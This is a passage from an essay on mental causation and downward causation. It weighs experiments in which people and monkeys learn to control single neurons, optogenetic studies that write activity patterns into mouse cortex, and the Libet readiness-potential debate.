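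They connect this with psychologists' distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. In fast thinking, the neurons adjust until they satisfy the current equation, while in slow thinking the system replaces that equation with another. They treat an equation as a belief, or as a desire if it leads to movements that make it true, and they say the mechanism that selects equations plays the role of the "I". On their account, consciousness arises only in systems with this feedback, and it has effects indirectly, by influencing which equations the system selects and so which connections change later.

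The dual-laws model implies that laws about neurons alone cannot explain how neurons behave, because what neuroscientists record comes from the interaction of the neural level with a higher one. This resembles Sperry's view that conscious states govern the cells that produce them. It also raises the question Sperry faced of whether any neuron does something that its chemistry and inputs would not have made it do. In a paper on agency, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2026) admit that their 2025 study left unclear how a system could have independent higher-level laws without violating physical ones.

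*Causal Stance* answers that physics and the study of causes use different languages. In physics, force equals mass times acceleration, and the equation can be read in either direction. But an engineer can change the acceleration by changing the force, and would find it much harder to control the force through the acceleration. Similarly, warming a room changes the reading on a thermometer, but altering the reading does not warm the room. Physical laws do not contain this asymmetry, and the paper argues that causal closure therefore cannot be a principle of physics. Physics requires only that earlier physical states determine later ones.

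In the causal language, they divide the system into a "mental" level, where the equations change, and a "physical" level of neurons and synapses, which the mental level influences. Closure is false in this language because the physical level does not determine its own future. In the language of physics, there is only one system, and its complete state determines what it does next. No extra force or energy is involved. They use the two languages to defend Davidson's position that mental events cause physical ones even though no strict laws govern the mind.

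They are right that closure is a philosophical claim about causes, but Kim can restate his problem without the word. If the complete physical state fixes every later movement, we can still ask what the mental level adds. They answer that it adds nothing to the *physical* description and appears only when we ask what would happen if someone intervened. Woodward would probably be satisfied with that, and an identity theorist could accept it too.

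The claim that neural laws are not enough is then much less dramatic. If "neural laws" covers only the neurons inside the modules, the claim is true, because another circuit affects those neurons. Laws about heart muscle alone likewise cannot explain why a heart speeds up when a nerve signals to it. If "neural laws" covers every neuron, including those that store and change the equations, then on the paper's own account the complete physical state determines what happens. Laws about all the neurons would fall short only because they leave out other physical things, such as the body or the outside world.

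A direct test would be to change the equation that a brain enforces and see whether the synapses change as the theory predicts. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi think this would be very difficult in a living brain and suggest building both levels into simulations or robots instead. Those could show what a network with two sets of laws can do, but not whether any animal has such a network.

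## People who control the firing of their own neurons

Nobody can yet change the equation that a living brain enforces, if brains enforce equations. But electrodes can record the firing of a single neuron in someone who is awake, and researchers can show that person the neuron's activity on a screen and ask them to change it.

### One picture against another

*On-line, voluntary control of human temporal lobe neurons* (2010), by Moran Cerf and colleagues, describes 12 patients in Los Angeles who controlled the firing of their own neurons. The patients had severe epilepsy that drugs did not control. Surgeons had put tiny electrodes into their brains to find where the seizures started, and the patients agreed to take part in experiments while they waited.

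The electrodes lay around the medial temporal lobe, which is important for memory. Some neurons there respond to a particular person or thing in almost any form. In *An extension of the localist representation theory*, Roy (2013) describes a neuron that fired for three pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey and for her written and spoken name.

The experiment went as follows:

1. Cerf asked each patient about their interests and put together about 100 pictures of people and things they cared about.
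2. The patient looked at the pictures while the electrodes recorded. The researchers chose four neurons, each of which responded to a different picture.
3. A random draw made one of the four pictures the target, and the patient saw it briefly.
4. The screen then showed the target overlaid with one of the other three pictures, each half faded. The patient tried to bring out the target by thinking about it.
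5. Ten times a second, a computer read the neurons and adjusted the image. If the target's neuron was firing faster than its rival's, the target became clearer and the other picture faded.
6. The trial ended when one picture had taken over the screen, or after ten seconds.

Patients succeeded in 596 of 864 trials, or 69 per cent. The wrong picture won 202 trials and time ran out in the other 66, so the target picture won about three quarters of the trials that did not time out. It should have won about half if the patients' efforts had made no difference. Some patients thought of the picture, while others repeated its name aloud or stared at one detail. Patients often succeeded on the first trial.

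Because the target was drawn at random, like the coin toss in Woodward's coffee experiment, a patient's goal did not depend on what the neurons were doing beforehand. So if the Marilyn Monroe neuron tended to fire faster when the target was Monroe, and not when it was someone else, the goal is very likely part of the reason. This is good evidence that goals change later neural activity.

This evidence is imperfect, because the glimpse of the target at the start of each trial could have set off its neuron without any effort. The screen also helped, because once the target became a little clearer, the sight of it would tend to excite its neuron, which would make the target clearer still. Abbott reports in *'Marilyn Monroe' neuron aids mind control* that the success rate fell below one third without this feedback.

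The most convincing trials are those in which the patient nearly failed. Sometimes the wrong picture made up 90 per cent of the image, so the screen was exciting the neuron for the wrong picture, but the patient still brought the target picture back. Caltech's *Controlling Individual Cortical Nerve Cells by Human Thought* gives the example of George Bush filling the screen while the patient tries to think of Bill Clinton. A leftover response to the first glimpse of Clinton is unlikely to explain such a late recovery.

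The patients were trying to think of Clinton, not to control a neuron, and the neuron's firing may be part of what thinking of Clinton consists of in a patient's brain. If so, the thinking did not cause the firing. The intention to think of Clinton is a better candidate for the cause, and since it came before the firing, nothing had to act on itself. The neuron's connection with Clinton may also be temporary. Sanders reports in *Mind over machine* that a few days into the experiments some of the neurons began to respond to pictures of Cerf.

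### A neuron that the experimenter picks

Cerf's neurons were already linked to the pictures. Eberhard Fetz had shown in *Operant conditioning of cortical unit activity* (1969) that control over a neuron does not require such a link. He recorded from single neurons in the motor cortex of monkeys and gave the animals a food pellet when a neuron fired fast. After several sessions, they could raise the rate of newly chosen neurons by 50 to 500 per cent. *A Learning Theory for Reward-Modulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity with Application to Biofeedback* describes how an illuminated meter showed the monkeys their progress. Its arm moved to the right as the neuron fired faster, and food came when the arm reached a certain point. Fetz could also train two neurons less than a millimetre apart independently of each other.

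A monkey might raise a motor neuron's firing rate just by moving its arm. In *Operant Conditioning of Specific Patterns of Neural and Muscular Activity*, Fetz and a colleague describe holding the arm in a cast and rewarding bursts of firing that came while the arm muscles stayed quiet. Neurons could fire without the muscles that were normally active with them. Moritz and Fetz (2011) later found that monkeys could learn to control nearly every neuron tested, and that how closely a neuron's firing had followed the direction of the monkey's movements made little difference.

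*Volitional control of individual neurons in the human brain* (Patel, Katz and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar experiment with 11 people who had epilepsy. The firing rate of one neuron set the height of a red square on a screen, and participants tried to hold the square above a line for half a second. The researchers chose the neuron mainly for its clear signal, regardless of what it normally responded to, and gave no advice about how to move the square. The neuron's firing rate rose significantly over the session in 10 of the 17 sessions, compared with about one expected by chance.

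Each trial continued until the participant succeeded, so a random burst of firing could also end a trial. But random bursts would not explain why the rate rose over a session, or why 101 of 116 neighbouring neurons showed no significant change around the moment of success. In the sessions where people learned, the chosen neuron's firing also became less correlated with that of its neighbours.

None of the participants could have had that particular neuron in mind. They knew only that the square went up, much as someone who raises an arm knows where the arm goes but not which muscle fibres shorten. They seem to have learned as Dretske's rat did. Something their brains happened to do brought success, which made it more likely to happen again.

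People may not need a conscious goal to change their brain activity. In a brain-scanning experiment, volunteers believed their feedback was random, yet many learned to shift the balance of activity between two visual areas. Epiphenomenalists can cite this result, but it shows only that a brain can change its activity without such a goal, not that Cerf's patients would have brought out Clinton just as often if they had been trying to bring out Bush.

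### Patterns that monkeys could not learn

This kind of control has limits. In *Neural constraints on learning*, Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014) recorded the activity of 85 to 91 groups of neurons in the motor cortex of two monkeys. The monkeys steered a cursor to one of eight targets by changing this activity, while their hands hardly moved. The researchers then changed the rule that turned firing into cursor movement and gave the monkeys several hundred trials to adapt.

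Two neurons are enough to show the idea. Suppose they share an input and so always fire at the same rate, which can be 10, 15 or 20 times a second. If we call the rates r₁ and r₂, three possible rules for the cursor's speed to the right are:

| Rule | Both at 10 | Both at 15 | Both at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| original: r₁ + r₂ − 30 | −10 | 0 | 10 |
| first change: 30 − (r₁ + r₂) | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| second change: r₁ − r₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

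After the first change, the monkey can still use the patterns it already produces, but it has to learn that their effects are now reversed. After the second, the cursor will not move until the monkey makes the two neurons fire at different rates.

In the real experiment, the usual patterns of joint activity formed a space of about ten dimensions, which Sadtler and colleagues call the intrinsic manifold. The monkeys generally regained good control of the cursor in the 42 analysed sessions where a new rule relied on patterns inside this space, but mostly did not in the 54 where it required patterns outside it. The researchers had made sure that both kinds of rule disrupted performance equally at first. When they restored the original rule, the monkeys were briefly clumsy if the new rule had relied on patterns inside the space, but not if it had required patterns outside it. The clumsiness suggests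 that they had adapted to the new rule. Quanta Magazine (2018) describes a follow-up in which the same group found that short-term learning reuses existing patterns.

Fetz trained neighbouring neurons independently, which suggests that some of these limits can be overcome, and Sadtler and colleagues think that practice over several days might help. *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex* (2026) describes a paralysed man who types through electrodes in his brain by trying to move his fingers. With long practice, his speed rose from 30–40 characters a minute to 110, although the computer decoded his activity no more accurately than before. Over a few hours, however, a goal seems mostly to select among patterns that the existing connections allow.

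The manifold is a summary of which combinations of activity occur, though a defender of downward causation might say that, as a feature of the whole population, it constrains each neuron. In the example, a shared input keeps the two neurons in step, and the equation r₁ = r₂ describes the result, as Rolls's formula did for the memory network. Sadtler and colleagues also suggest that patterns of joint activity may be better candidates than single neurons for what an animal controls voluntarily. That would suit List and Menzies, who look for causes at a coarser scale than individual spikes, but these patterns are still neural.

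### Writing a pattern into the brain

In all these experiments, a machine turned the firing into something outside the brain, such as a moving cursor or a pellet of food. Researchers can test whether a pattern of firing matters to an animal's own behaviour by producing it themselves with optogenetics, which uses light to activate chosen neurons. Dalgleish, Russell and colleagues (2020), in *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?*, did this in the part of the mouse cortex that handles touch from the whiskers. The mice could detect the activation of about 14 neurons, and activating more than about 37 improved detection only slightly.

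In 2019, James Marshel and colleagues studied mice that had learned to tell stripes at one angle from stripes at another. When the researchers used light to activate neurons in the visual cortex that responded most to one of the angles, the mice behaved as if they had seen stripes at that angle. Luis Carrillo-Reid and colleagues reported the same year that activating two neurons could be enough, if their firing set off the rest of a group that normally fired together. In 2020, Nick Robinson and colleagues used light to activate small numbers of place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular location. This changed where mice behaved as if they had reached a reward site.

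Which neurons fire matters, as well as how many. Andrei, Pojoga and colleagues (2019), in *Integration of cortical population signals for visual perception*, used light to raise firing rates in the visual cortex of macaques. The rates rose by similar amounts in all conditions, but the monkeys became better at detecting a stimulus only when the extra firing came from neurons tuned to that stimulus. The spatial arrangement of the neurons also matters. According to *The logic of recurrent circuits in the primary visual cortex*, a compact group of similarly tuned neurons suppresses nearby neurons with different preferences, whereas a spread-out group excites them.

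Artificially activating neurons can even take the place of showing an animal something. *Causal role for sleep-dependent reactivation of learning-activated sensory ensembles for fear memory* describes an experiment in which mice looked at stripes at one angle while a genetic method tagged the neurons that responded, so that light could later activate them. Eleven days later, without showing the mice any stripes, the researchers used light to activate those neurons once a second and gave the mice foot shocks. Twelve hours later, the mice froze more when they saw stripes at the original angle than at a different angle. Researchers had not artificially activated the reaching monkey's neurons in this way and could only read its plans.

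Doctors can alter a person's thoughts with electric current, though much more crudely. *Intrusive Thoughts Elicited by Direct Electrical Stimulation during Stereo-Electroencephalography* reports on a 35-year-old woman with epilepsy. When doctors stimulated a spot in her left frontal lobe, she said it caused "the disappearance of the word in my mind" and put something else in its place.

These results leave little doubt that the arrangement of neural activity affects behaviour. If "information" means physical pattern, it has causal power in the weak sense, as the shape of a key does. But whatever the mice experienced when the light came on presumably changed along with the pattern, so the experiments cannot show that the experience had an effect of its own. Baumgartner raised the same difficulty about the monkey's plan.

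### Decoded and used

The brain may not use all the information that a scientist can extract from one of its areas. A mechanic can tell how fast an engine is turning from the noise of its exhaust, but the noise plays no part in running the engine. Caltech's *Imagine That* (2026) describes an experiment by Varun Wadia and colleagues, who found that many of the neurons that are active when someone looks at an object are also active when they imagine it. But Fleming and Dijkstra, in *A neuronal basis for mental imagery*, note that a computer could tell from a small number of these neurons whether the person was seeing or imagining. They add that nobody knows how the brain tells the difference.

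Suppose that one neuron fires 12 times a second when someone sees a cup and 8 times when they imagine it, while a second neuron fires 8 times for seeing and 12 for imagining. A computer that subtracts the second neuron's rate from the first's can always distinguish the two, because it gets 4 for seeing and −4 for imagining. If seeing and imagining are equally common, the two neurons together carry 1 bit about which is happening. But a third neuron that adds their signals gets 20 either way, so its total input carries 0 bits. For the brain to use the difference, some cells would have to respond to it, and changing it would have to change something else in the brain or in what the person does.

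In experiments that connect a brain to a machine, the machine uses the neurons' firing, which can make it hard to see whether the rest of the brain uses it too. In each of Patel's sessions, the researchers made a red square depend on how fast a chosen neuron fired, a link that did not exist before the session. The participants' success shows that they could learn to change the neuron's firing, but it is little evidence of what the rest of the brain had been doing with that firing. The same caution applies to the wrist position that Rosas and colleagues estimated from a monkey's cortex.

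Experiments that write activity into a brain are better evidence that the brain uses a pattern of activity. In Andrei's experiment, scientists could measure the added firing in every condition, but it helped the monkeys only when it came from the right neurons. This shows only that later cells respond differently to different arrangements. Scientists supply the descriptions, such as "vertical stripes" or "an imagined cup", and the question from Dretske's coin example remains: does the brain respond to a pattern *because* of its meaning?

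### Two co-authors describe one result

Two of Cerf's co-authors described their result differently. The neuroscientist Christof Koch told Caltech that he was most excited by the influence of one brain area on another. In his account, the area holding the instruction to think of Clinton excites the Clinton neurons in the medial temporal lobe and suppresses those for Bush. The neurosurgeon Itzhak Fried said in UCLA Health's *Mind over matter* that "thought alone can shape and override the reality of the visual input".

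An identity theorist thinks both descriptions are right, because the stored instruction is the patient's intention. An epiphenomenalist prefers Koch's description. She says the stored instruction alone controls the firing, and the feeling of concentrating on Clinton merely accompanies that instruction. She too would expect the 596 successes.

A defender of downward causation can use Fried's words to say that a conscious person controls single neurons in their own brain. But if Koch is right, one group of neurons affects another, and no whole has to act on its own parts. Sperry's talk of overpowering would be correct only if a Clinton neuron fired contrary to its own chemistry and inputs, and recordings from four neurons per patient could not show that.

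The patient's understanding of the task clearly made a difference in the weak sense. A patient who mistakenly believed that the target was Bush would presumably have brought out Bush, so the outcome depended on what the patient took the instruction to be, whether or not they were right. But that patient's neurons would also have stored a different instruction.

### Why the clock does not settle it

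The physiologist Benjamin Libet asked volunteers to move whenever they felt like it, and to note on a clock when they first felt the will to move. An electrical signal he recorded from the scalp, called the readiness potential, began several hundred milliseconds before the movement and also before the reported moment of will. *Neurons as will and representation* (Fried, 2022) reviews this experiment and its successors. In later recordings from patients, single neurons in the frontal lobe changed their firing a second or more before the reported moment of will, and researchers could use this activity to predict when the person would report the decision. Many people have concluded from this timing that the conscious decision comes too late to have any effect.

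Fried also sets out the criticisms. Participants have to time their own mental states very precisely, which is hard. Aaron Schurger and colleagues argue that the readiness potential may reflect random fluctuations. If brain activity drifts up and down, and a movement happens whenever it drifts past some threshold, every recording will be high just before a movement. An average of many recordings, lined up by the time of the movement, will then show a steady climb, even if the person had decided nothing when the climb began. Uri Maoz and colleagues found the readiness potential before arbitrary choices but not before choices that made a real difference.

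Even if we set these criticisms aside, the order of events does not show that the decision had no effect. The volunteers reported that their will to move came before the movement, early enough to cause it. It could still be a cause even though something else came before it. The father decided he wanted the oven off before he wrote the note, but the note still got it turned off. An identity theorist expects a decision to have earlier neural causes, like every other neural event, and an epiphenomenalist expects neural activity before the feeling of deciding. The results would surprise only someone who thinks that decisions begin without any preparation in the brain.

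Electrical stimulation separates the urge to move from the movement more directly. Fried reports that a current in the supplementary motor area, towards the top of the frontal lobe, can give a patient the urge to make a particular movement, and that a stronger current eventually produces movement. Stimulating the parietal lobe may give patients a strong desire to move, but increasing the current does not make them move. Stimulating the primary motor cortex produces a movement that patients experience as coming from outside them. So a movement can happen without an urge, but this does not show that urges do nothing when they are present.
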